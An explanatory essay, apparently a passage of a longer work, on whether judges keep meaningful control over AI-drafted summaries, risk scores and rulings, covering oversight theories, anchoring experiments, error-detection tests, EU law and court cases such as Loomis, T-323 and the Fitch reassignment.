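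A judge who relies on an officially approved score is in much the same position with the 62%. Better explanations would help, but Santoni de Sio has since written that they are neither necessary nor sufficient to close gaps in responsibility. This seems right for courts, because a judge who cannot explain the 62% can still avoid merely passing it on by giving it no weight, and an explanation is of little use to a judge who has no time to read it.

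All this makes the two conditions hard to use as a checklist. *Meaningful human control* (2021) observed that nobody had yet described the general properties a system needs to meet these conditions in practice. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the medical literature, found no consistent account of which conditions are essential, although tracing and tracking were among the most often mentioned.

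### What the person in charge needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the person who supervises the system, partly to clarify what the European Union's duty of human oversight requires. In their view, oversight mainly exists to reduce risk, and a person oversees a system effectively if and only if he or she has causal power, epistemic access (the necessary knowledge), self-control and fitting intentions. Someone with the first three is morally responsible for what happens, and someone who also has fitting intentions will try to prevent harm.

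**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A disconnected stop button gives its user only a "pseudo-option". The judge in the release case has causal power because the draft has no force without a signature, but a court's software could reduce this power.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a way to test for it. They describe a person and a machine as one computation in which the machine sometimes puts a question to the person. They call this a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different final results. If F(x, a) is the result for file x when the judge gives answer a, a real query requires at least two possible answers, a and b, for which

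F(x, a) ≠ F(x, b).

Stopping the process does not count as a different result. Suppose the software lets the judge either approve a draft refusal or send it back, and every draft sent back returns as a refusal. The judge can delay the refusal but cannot turn it into a release, which Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring. A judge who chooses between refusal and release at the end has one real query, while a judge who corrects the summary, asks further questions and redirects the draft has many. Chiodo and colleagues favour repeated involvement because it gives people more chances to notice problems, but they acknowledge that it makes the process harder to predict. The test shows only that the judge could change the outcome, not how likely the judge is to do so.

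**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and respond to it. The judge should know that summaries can leave out documents, and how well the score has worked for similar prisoners, but need not know everything about the software. Sterz and colleagues stress that understanding a system's inputs can be as important as understanding its outputs. If nobody scanned page 640, the judge could not learn from the summary why it omits the psychiatrist's report.

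**Self-control** means being able to choose any of the available courses of action and carry it out. An exhausted judge may know that the file needs reading but be unable to concentrate on it. A supervisor cannot do the job effectively if it is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Whoever plans the court's day is therefore partly responsible for the judge's self-control. If the administration schedules ten release decisions for one afternoon and the tenth gets little attention, it cannot blame the judge's character.

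**Fitting intentions** are those that suit the role. A judge who mainly wants to clear a backlog may have the power, knowledge and energy to check a draft, and still not do it. Sterz and colleagues warn of conflicts between roles when the person who supervises a system also uses it. A judge does both, and every hour spent checking the summary reduces the time it saves. Holding people accountable can encourage them to be careful, but someone who must file a report after every override may prefer to leave a doubtful output alone.

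According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), designers may be unable to stop people with ill intent or conflicting interests from supervising badly, but they can make good intentions more likely by making the work motivating and satisfying. For a judge, that probably means answering real questions instead of ticking boxes.

The four conditions are more practical than tracking and tracing because a court can ask about each one separately. They are still vague about how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that different settings require different amounts, but they don't say how much any particular setting requires.

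Sterz and colleagues' focus on risk creates a deeper problem for courts, because if a system eventually made fewer mistakes than the judges supervising it, reducing risk might be a reason to remove the judges. They accept that oversight can have other purposes, such as accountability, and see no obvious conflict with their account. But their four conditions describe what a judge needs to supervise the system without explaining why a judge should supervise it.

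### Which errors a judge can find

Whether a judge knows enough to catch an error depends on the kind of error. In their 2026 paper, the German court presidents rank four mistakes a language model might make, from the least to the most dangerous, according to how easily a person can detect them:

1. **An invented precedent.** The judge looks up the reference and finds that the ruling does not exist. This takes little effort.
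2. **A missed precedent.** A judge will notice only if he or she already knows the ruling or searches for it. Even without it, a trained lawyer can usually reach a defensible answer, but a court should engage with the existing case law.
3. **An invented witness.** The judge may not know the file well enough to be suspicious. But if the summary says where the witness appears, the judge can turn to that page, and an apparently important witness gives the judge a reason to do so.
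4. **An omitted witness**, such as the only one who contradicts the others. Nothing in the summary prompts the judge to look for this person.

The ranking combines two distinctions. The first is between statements about the law and statements about the facts, which judges are less equipped to assess. The presidents give the example of a dispute over building defects, in which a system lists what each side alleges. A judge without technical knowledge may be unable to tell whether the system has understood an allegation correctly, and a plausible list may bias the judge towards accepting it. The second distinction is between adding something false, which gives the judge something to check, and leaving out something true.

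A judge can confirm that a witness appears on page 212 by reading that page, but confirming that the summary has left out no important witness can mean reading the whole file. Spot checks are not much help. If a psychiatrist's report takes up one page out of 900, a judge who reads 90 pages at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If it takes up three pages, the chance of finding at least one of them is about 27%. Searching for the word "psychiatrist" would work much better, but only if the judge already suspects that such a report exists.

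A judge who reads everything gains little from the summary, so the presidents suggest lowering the threshold for what the system treats as relevant. Suppose 20 passages in the file matter. With a high threshold, the system might list 22 passages and include only 18 of the 20. With a low one, it might list 100 and include all 20. The judge then has more to read, but still much less than 900 pages. A lower threshold helps if the system ranked the psychiatrist's report too low, but not if the scan was illegible.

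A court can also show the prisoner's lawyer a list of the documents behind the summary. The prisoner probably remembers talking to a psychiatrist, so the lawyer may notice within minutes that the psychiatrist's report is missing.

The presidents also consider whether a system should have to be more accurate when people are less able to check its output. A court would then demand more accuracy from a tool that summarises evidence than from one that searches for precedents. Some lawyers argue that expected supervision should not affect the standard. It is sensible to demand more where checking is difficult, but demanding less where checking is easy would be risky, since a judge who could check may not do so. American courts have issued documents citing fake cases even though looking up a citation takes a minute.

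The ranking does not cover the 62%, which the judge cannot check against the file.

### Recording a view before seeing the output

If a judge sees the system's output first, nobody can know what the judge would have thought without it. Sterz and colleagues discuss a suggestion from earlier researchers that supervisors should receive the output only after forming their own view. They use a judge to illustrate the danger of seeing it earlier. A high risk score can act as an anchor, a starting point that pulls later estimates towards it and makes people notice evidence that supports it.

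*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this order. In the first, 150 members of the public in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made this rating correct in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half the participants gave their own view before they saw the rating, and half gave it afterwards.

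In the case with the wrong rating, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the correct answer, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the rating. This advantage largely disappeared when participants had the wrong rating in front of them and had to confirm or change it. At that step, 43.2% of those who had judged first gave the correct answer, compared with 34.2% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Few participants adopted the wrong rating. Of the 74 who had judged first, 10 did so and 32 chose "medium".

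The order also had a drawback, because people who saw the rating first did better when it was correct. Among them, 63.2% got both correctly rated cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged without the rating.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 across nine cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the system wrongly indicated guilt, people who judged before seeing the system's rating gave an average of 18.1, and those who saw it first gave 28.2. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Those who made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's assessment were the most accurate.

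None of these experiments reproduces a judge with a long file and a duty to give reasons. They do suggest that forming a view before seeing the system's output protects that view from the system's influence, but not necessarily the final decision. The written record of the first view is therefore the most useful part of the procedure. If the judge notes "release, because of the treatment reports" and later signs a refusal, the judge and perhaps an appeal court can see that something changed. The change may be proper, for instance if the system's draft drew attention to an assault the judge had overlooked. A sentence explaining the change would show whether the judge made it because of a new ground or only because of a number.

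The judge has to read the file before recording a view, so this check works better for drafts and scores than for summaries. It also works only if the judge takes the note seriously, because a judge who writes "probably refuse" on every file before opening it follows the procedure without learning anything from it.

### Removing or changing the output

Two other checks adapt the "if it were otherwise" reasoning behind the tracking condition, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not propose them for courts.

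The simpler check is to ask whether the ruling would stand without the system's output. The judge, or an appeal court, crosses out everything that depends on the score and considers what is left. If the assault, the unfinished treatment programme and the housing problem justify refusal on their own, the ruling stands.

That shows that the other reasons justify the refusal, but not that they produced it. Asking the judge afterwards is unreliable, because nobody can disregard the 62% after seeing it. A court can get better evidence by giving the file, without the score or the draft, to a colleague. If the colleague grants release, the two judges may just differ in their judgment, so one comparison proves little. Over many cases, a court could withhold the output at random, as the researchers in Wisconsin did with the bail score. This would show how much the output changes decisions on average,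 but not whether it changed the decision about this prisoner.

A judge may still be in control of a ruling that fails the check, but then needs good grounds for trusting the output and must disclose it.

The other check is to change the output and see whether the ruling changes. A court cannot deliberately mislead a judge about a real prisoner, so it would have to use closed or invented files. Suppose 40 judges receive the same closed file. Half get a draft that refuses release, and 15 of those 20 (75%) refuse. The other half get an equally well-written draft that grants release, and 7 of those 20 (35%) refuse. If no judge rules against a draft just to defy it, the draft's recommendation decided the ruling for about four judges in ten. With so few judges the estimate would be rough, but a difference that large ought to worry a court.

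The result the court should hope for depends on what it changes. Whether a draft recommends release or refusal is not evidence, so reversing the recommendation should make no difference. An accurate score is evidence, so some judges may rightly respond if it falls from 62% to 20%. If refusals stop as soon as the score drops from 61% to 59%, the judges are probably applying a cut-off instead of weighing the score with everything else. The court should also change the facts in the file. If judges still refuse release after the court adds strong evidence for it and leaves the draft unchanged, their decisions are not tracking the reasons in the file.

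### Planting errors

Sterz and colleagues recommend training in which people encounter system errors, because this practice can help them spot later ones. A court could use the same exercise as a test by putting known errors into summaries and drafts and counting how many the judges find.

The German presidents' ranking shows why the court should count each kind of error separately. Suppose it plants 25 of each:

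| Planted error | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Invented precedent | 23 of 25 | 92% |
| Missed precedent | 13 of 25 | 52% |
| Invented witness | 18 of 25 | 72% |
| Omitted witness | 4 of 25 | 16% |
| All errors | 58 of 100 | 58% |

These judges miss 21 of 25 omitted witnesses, which is much worse than the overall figure of 58% suggests. A court that planted only fake precedents, the easiest errors to invent, would wrongly conclude that its judges were excellent supervisors.

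Whoever plants an error and marks the results must know the correct answer. A method the German court presidents describe for testing language models could help. Testers divide an answer into separate pieces of information, check whether each is correct and relevant, and then check whether the answer leaves out anything essential. Preparing a test file with a planted error takes a lot of expert work, but a court can reuse it with many judges.

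Courts should test judges with planted errors in rehearsals rather than in live cases. Live tests would give more realistic results, and the software could reveal each error before the judge was able to sign. But a judge who has read about an invented threat may find it hard to disregard, and a prisoner should not have to bear that risk for the sake of quality control. Judges who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so courts should treat rehearsal results as a best case. Courts should also leave some files without planted errors, to identify judges who find every error only because they object to everything.

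### Why override counts mislead

The easiest check is to count how often judges depart from the output, which a court's software can do automatically. Agudo and colleagues cite a count by Saura and Aragó for RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials disagreed with it in only 3.2% of cases, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. That looks like excessive trust, but the count alone isn't enough to show this, because the poor result concerns only the high ratings and the officials may have been right to accept most of the others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that American judges override risk scores more often, but that doing so doesn't always improve their decisions.

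In an invented example, a system advises release or refusal in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50. A judge reviews all the advice and, on average, reverses 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 47.5 of the 950 right ones. The judge therefore overrides the system in 67.5 cases, or 6.75%. A court administration might see this rate as a sign of healthy scepticism.

But 30 of the original errors remain, and the judge has added 47.5 new ones. The total rises from 50 to 77.5. Reversing 6.75% of the recommendations at random would produce the same override rate while correcting only about 3 of the 50 errors, and a more skilful judge with that rate could remove most of them:

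| Who reviews the advice | Wrong advice reversed (of 50) | Right advice reversed (of 950) | Override rate | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| The judge in the example | 20 | 47.5 | 6.75% | 77.5 |
| Random reversal | 3.4 | 64.1 | 6.75% | 110.8 |
| A more skilful judge | 45 | 22.5 | 6.75% | 27.5 |

In general, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the judge reverses, and f the share of right ones that the judge reverses. Then:

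override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

The judge improves on the system only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f, where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the judge corrects, and f is the share of its right recommendations that the judge reverses. With e at 5% and c at 40%, f would have to be below about 2.1%, but the judge reverses 5% of the right recommendations. Because right recommendations are so much more common than wrong ones, reversing even a small share of them can outweigh the benefit of correcting a good share of the errors. Improving on the system therefore becomes harder as the system becomes more accurate.

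If judges rarely override the system's advice, they may be checking it carefully and agreeing, or they may not be checking it at all. If a court set a target for overrides, judges could meet it by rejecting advice at random. If it required a special report for each override, judges would probably override less often, even if the quality of the advice stayed the same.

To learn whether review helps, a court needs to estimate both c and f by having other judges decide a sample of the cases again without seeing the advice. The sample must include cases in which the judge and the system agreed. In the example, these number 932.5 on average and contain the 30 errors that nobody corrected, so a random sample of 100 of them would include about three of the errors. Reviewers will not always agree on the right answer in a release case, but they can at least identify rulings that overlooked something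 like page 640.

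## The tests that legislation and courts apply

A court can check whether its judges control their decisions by planting errors in a system's output, withholding the output at random or having colleagues decide cases again. The law relies on different tests. Some legislation sets conditions that apply before a judge uses a system, and appeal courts examine rulings already issued. The hardest case for all of these tests is a judge who signs a draft refusal without reading it when the draft looks sound.

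### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, the rule is easy to avoid, because a decision that a person has signed is no longer solely automated.

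The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this escape route in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

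The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision. Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has serious effects. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA was profiling people, which means using software to evaluate them. The effects were serious because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The score therefore played a "determining role".

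The CJEU wanted to stop companies from avoiding Article 22 by having a machine do the assessment and somebody else issue the refusal. It also wanted to protect the applicant's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not owe her this information, and the bank generally would not have it. The judge in the release case is in the bank's position, since a judge who refuses release because of the 62% cannot tell the prisoner what produced it.

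A legislature can authorise a score that falls under Article 22 if the law also protects the people affected. They must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. In a 2025 case about an Austrian phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, the CJEU explained what information such people can demand. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, and a copy of the formula is not enough for that. It may be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result. A prisoner could learn the same thing if the risk system were run again without the failed drug test.

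In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the data protection lawyers Boardman and Lölfing summarise the SCHUFA test as whether lenders "rely heavily" on the scores. Because the test concerns what happens in practice, it could expose a court whose judges nearly always follow a score but insist that they decide for themselves. But judges who agree with a score might have made the same decision without it, as often happened in the Wisconsin bail trial. The CJEU did not ask how lenders would have decided without the score.

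The test can also miss individual failures. A judge who reads most files carefully but signs drafts unread on busy Friday afternoons may depart from the system often enough to pass, although the careful reading on other days does not help the prisoners who had their hearings on those Fridays.

### How far the rule reaches courts

SCHUFA concerned a credit agency, a lender and a contract, but the GDPR also covers courts. Data protection authorities, however, may not supervise what courts do in their judicial capacity. Member states may also restrict people's rights under Article 22 to protect judicial independence and judicial proceedings, even though those rights could help to keep a human in charge.

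The release case would fall outside the GDPR because a separate EU directive from 2016 governs personal data in criminal justice, including the execution of sentences. Article 11 of the directive bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless the law authorises them and provides safeguards, again including human intervention. The wording is so similar to the GDPR's that a court could well apply the reasoning in SCHUFA, although the CJEU was interpreting only the GDPR in that case.

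If a court did so, whoever calculated the 62% would need legal authority for the calculation whenever judges drew strongly on the number. The prisoner might also gain better access to the reasons for the score. The ruling on release would still be the judge's own, because SCHUFA treated the agency's scoring as a separate, earlier decision but did not hold that the refusal was no longer the bank's decision.

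### Which court systems count as high-risk

Article 22 protects people from certain decisions, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates the systems that judges use. The Act places the strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Both the summary and the draft in the release case fit this description.

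Article 6(3) makes an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or perform a preparatory task. According to the Act's introduction, indexing and searching files can count as preparatory, and polishing the language of a finished document can count as improving completed work.

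The index of 900 pages would therefore probably qualify for the exception, and so would a tool that improves the style of a ruling the judge has written. The summary is harder to classify. It prepares the decision in the ordinary sense, but if it omits the psychiatrist's report on page 640, it may change the outcome. The exception could reasonably cover a tool that helps the judge find documents, but not one whose output the judge reads instead of the documents. The provider (usually the company that makes the system) first assesses whether the exception applies and has to document that assessment, and it has an interest in calling its product preparatory.

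The exception never applies to systems that profile people. The 62% figure is a profile of the prisoner, so the system's maker could not claim the exception by calling the figure preparatory, however little weight the judge gave it.

A different provision, in force since February 2025, bans systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not apply to tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts connected with a crime. It probably does not cover a score that relies mainly on past convictions and that a judge considers together with the file, but it might cover one based on a prisoner's personality and address.

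General chatbots are hard to classify under this scheme because a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends, and a chatbot's maker may not intend it for judges. The Act treats anyone who gives such a system a new, high-risk purpose as its provider. On a strict reading, a court that told its judges to interpret statutes with a chatbot would take on all of a provider's duties, which were written with software companies in mind. The consequences are less clear if a single judge uses the chatbot without telling anybody.

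According to Recital 61, part of the Act's introduction, AI may support judges' decision-making power or their independence but should not replace it, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not high-risk. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but impose no duties. "Human-driven" is also vague. It must mean more than a judge's signature, or the recital would add nothing to the judge's existing legal power, but a court cannot tell from the phrase how much more involvement is required.

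### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 is more specific. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The person who does this must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
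- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the organisation that uses the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together with Article 14, this covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. These duties also go beyond the CJEU's test in SCHUFA, because a judge who can interpret an output has some understanding of the grounds for it. But the Act does not guarantee that a useful interpretation exists. If the best available tool can only show that the drug test added about 10 points, Article 14 does not clearly require a more readable model.

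The larger gap is that the duty in Article 14 concerns the design of the system and the organisation around it, so a judge's failure to use the opportunity for oversight does not by itself violate it. A court could buy a well-documented drafting tool, train every judge about automation bias and put a large "reject" button beside each draft. That might satisfy Article 14 in full, yet a judge could still sign fifty drafts in an afternoon without opening a file. The duty could still help indirectly. "Support" under Article 26 should arguably include time, and a prisoner's lawyer could point out that a judge with ten minutes per file lacked that support.

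Article 86 deals more directly with individual decisions. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that used the high-risk system. A judge who signed a decision without reading it would have to admit this or give a false account. But the explanation comes after the decision, and nobody checks it unless the prisoner pursues the matter.

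None of the duties on high-risk court systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU published the law on 24 July 2026 and it came into force three days later. The new date for systems listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The postponement covers the classification rules as well as the duties in Articles 14 and 26, so until then European courts will have to rely mainly on data protection law, national law and their own guidelines.

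### Loomis and the secret score

American courts have had to deal with risk scores without a comparable statute. The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016.

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, which rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

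Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He could not check whether the score was accurate, because the company kept its method secret. The score also described groups of offenders rather than him individually, and it took his sex into account.

The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information behind the score, which came from public records and his own answers. It accepted that COMPAS used sex to improve accuracy, and found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in sentencing him. On whether the sentence was individual, the court held that a judge could consider the score together with other information. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the determinative factor in deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also explain which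 other factors independently support the sentence.

The court also ordered that reports with COMPAS scores carry written warnings. A judge must read, for example, that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores come from group data, and that some researchers have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. These warnings are hard to act on because a judge who knows that scores may be too high for some groups still does not know whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much.

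The distinction between considering a factor and treating it as determinative is less clear than it seems. Suppose that everything else in the file leaves the judge in the release case undecided, and the 62% score leads the judge to refuse release. The score then determined the outcome, even if the judge gave it little weight. But if a score may never change the outcome, there is no point in considering it. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the distinction in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, which raises the same problem.

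The requirement that other factors independently support the sentence better explains the ruling in *Loomis*. An appeal court can apply it by disregarding the risk score and checking whether the other factors are sufficient. The judge had named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, but this did not matter because he later said that he had used it to corroborate other factors and would have given the same sentence without it. No appeal court can verify such a statement, and the judge himself may not know whether it is true.

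A judge who refuses release on seeing the 62%, and then cites the assault, the treatment programme and the housing, would pass the *Loomis* test. So would a judge who signed a machine-written draft listing those grounds. Passing the test is therefore much weaker evidence of a judge's own thinking than it was in 2016, before language models could supply the independent reasons.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but would also have required a judge who considers a risk tool to put on record a meaningful process of reasoning about its relevance, strengths and weaknesses. She wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. The lawyers on both sides could explain little about how it worked, despite repeated questions, and her colleagues had turned down the company's request to submit a brief. Her proposal would make the judge engage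 with the grounds for the score, but she made it in a separate opinion that does not bind Wisconsin's judges.

### Whether ChatGPT had replaced the judge

Colombia's Constitutional Court has considered the question of control more directly than any of these courts. Its ruling T-323 of 2024 concerned a child with autism whose mother wanted a health insurer to waive fees for treatment and pay for transport. A lower court ruled for the child, and in January 2023 an appeal judge in Cartagena, Juan Manuel Padilla, upheld that decision. His ruling included four questions to ChatGPT and its answers.

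Some of Padilla's questions concerned the main issues in the case. He asked whether a child with autism was exempt from the fees, and even whether courts should grant claims like this one. He wrote in the ruling that the purpose was to save drafting time, not to replace the judge's decision, and that he would check the information first.

The Constitutional Court asked whether ChatGPT had replaced Judge Padilla's own reasoning, which would have violated the right to due process. It concluded that ChatGPT had not, because Padilla had reasoned and reached his decision before he used it. The court also ordered the body that administers Colombia's judiciary to issue guidelines on generative AI, which it did in December 2024.

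The court made a fairly narrow ruling that this use of ChatGPT did not breach due process. It also set out principles for other judges, including transparency, verification, human control and the rule that AI must not substitute for human rationality. Those principles will probably matter more to Colombian judges than the outcome of the case, but the court did not have to apply them to a judge who had broken them.

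The test rightly focuses on whether the tool has replaced the judge's reasoning, which happens when a judge signs a draft without reading it, even if every sentence is correct. It also emphasizes the order of events, as do the American judges who let AI write only after they have decided. Compliance is hard to prove, because an appeal court can see the order of the paragraphs in a ruling but not the order in which the judge thought of them. Padilla made the court's task easier by printing his questions. A judge who had asked ChatGPT whether to grant the claim, adopted the answer and then written three pages of law above it would have left a similar text, or could have omitted any mention of ChatGPT.

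The order in which a judge reads the draft and decides is also an imperfect guide. The Colombian test favours a judge who decides hastily before reading the draft, although one who reads it first may test it more thoroughly.

### An order with invented parties

Judge Henry Wingate, of the federal court in Mississippi, was one of the two American judges who had to correct documents in 2025 because a staff member had used AI. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit took the case, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, away from him. Teachers, students, parents and others had challenged a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges, and Wingate had blocked parts of it.

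His first order, of 20 July 2025, named eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties and attributed four phrases to the law that appear nowhere in it (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). It cited declarations from four people who, in the appeal court's words, "may not even exist". It also claimed without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

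The state pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date, refused to restore the original to the public record, and called the mistakes "clerical". In August he issued a longer-lasting injunction that incorporated the corrected order, which still contained invented material, according to the appeal ruling quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026). The corrected order cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). A newspaper had questioned this citation in July 2025.

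Wingate explained himself in a letter to the federal courts' administration, which passed it on to a senator. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a drafting assistant, and someone had published an early draft without the usual review. Wingate (2025) blamed "a lapse in human oversight". He wrote that he had used "clerical" to mean a failure to confirm certain information, not an error in the core legal reasoning.

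#### What the Fifth Circuit decided

All three appeal judges agreed to set aside the injunction and send the case back to a different judge. They did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and they imposed no sanction on Wingate. Robinson notes that Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph of the opinion, which contains these orders. Two of the three judges therefore supported the criticism of how Wingate used AI.

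The Fifth Circuit has two tests for reassigning a case, and the majority found that this one met both. Extracts in National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) show how it applied the one with three factors:

- Would the judge have substantial difficulty setting aside views that rested on mistaken findings? The majority thought so, partly because Wingate might be tempted to prove that he had been right all along.
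- Would returning the case to him damage public respect for the courts? It would, since he would be ruling on entirely different facts and law.
- Would a new judge cause more waste than the change was worth? The majority thought not, especially as its own ruling had clarified the law.

The other test is whether the proceedings appear impartial. The majority found that an objective observer might question whether they were, according to the law firm Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

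Neither test is specific to AI, and both would apply equally to a judge who had invented the plaintiffs himself. The majority also found serious mistakes of law, including misreadings of Supreme Court precedents, so the ruling does not establish that invented material alone would have led the court to take the case away from Wingate. The ruling's most quoted line suggests that "perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" had manipulated the law, but this is a jibe, not a finding about who did the reasoning. In February 2026 another panel of the same court had remarked that AI must not replace legal judgment, but according to The Volokh Conspiracy, the panel was commenting on an interview that may not have concerned the case before it.

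#### Deleting the false facts

The part of *Fitch* most relevant to control is the complaint that Wingate "merely excised" the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the appeal judges asked at the hearing whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

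This is close to checking whether the ruling survives when an output is removed. Wingate in effect answered that it did, because the errors had not affected his core reasoning. That may be true, but it is not reassuring. When an order first cites four witnesses and three cancelled programmes, then reaches the same result without any of them, the result may rest on strong independent grounds, or the judge may have decided on it before anybody looked at the evidence. Readers can tell which only if the judge explains why the remaining grounds are sufficient, and Wingate did not. The majority said only that this "may already evince" difficulty in setting aside his earlier views.

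#### What the ruling would miss

The mistakes in the *Fitch* order were obvious to anyone who knew the case, and the defendants could see at once that it named the wrong plaintiffs. But on Wingate's account, the underlying failure was that a draft was issued as a court order without the final review. If Perplexity had made no mistakes that day, the order would have looked respectable, and probably nobody would have discovered that it had missed that review.

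Other cases have come to light in the same way. According to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, an appeal court in Georgia overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake case law. Dechert describes an Oklahoma judge who drafted an order citing two cases that do not exist. He later told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research. The German court presidents rank invented precedents as the easiest errors to detect, and fewer will appear as language models improve. Appeal courts could then lose their main way of noticing that a judge did not check a draft, while omissions like page 640 continue.

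Wingate's new procedures have a similar bias. A second clerk now reviews every draft before he sees it, and staff print every cited case from a legal database and attach it to the final version. These precautions are sensible and would have exposed *Cousins* in minutes, but they would not reveal that a draft had left out a witness.

The appeal judges could examine the original order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion. They called this lucky.

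### Total delegation and immunity from suit

T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer who represented himself, sued the judge in his divorce case, Mari Parlade, in federal court in Nevada, claiming that she had let AI decide his motions. The court dismissed the suit, *Phillips v. Parlade*, on 12 August 2026.

Phillips's evidence was weak. Parlade had rejected five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules require. Phillips said that the heading was there, but not in capital letters. Yona explains in *No Can Sue* that Phillips concluded that AI had reviewed the motions and failed to recognise the heading, and that Parlade had not looked at them herself. A simple text search or a tired clerk could make that mistake. A modern language model would be less likely to, since it can usually recognise a heading in either form.

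American judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even if they acted maliciously. The exceptions are nonjudicial acts and acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, and that Parlade had not performed a judicial act if she had relied "wholly on artificial intelligence", without any human thought.

Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, quotes four factors for deciding whether an act is judicial: whether it is a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. The court reasoned that issuing a ruling is plainly a normal judicial function and that this ruling concerned Phillips's own case. He had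 not alleged that anything happened outside the judge's chambers, and he cited no authority for his claim about jurisdiction.

The court decided that an allegation of total delegation does not defeat immunity. It did not find that Parlade had used AI, and Berman points out that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. The court also did not hold that a judge may lawfully delegate a ruling to a machine. Immunity protects judges even when they act unlawfully, and a litigant who objects to a ruling is supposed to appeal.

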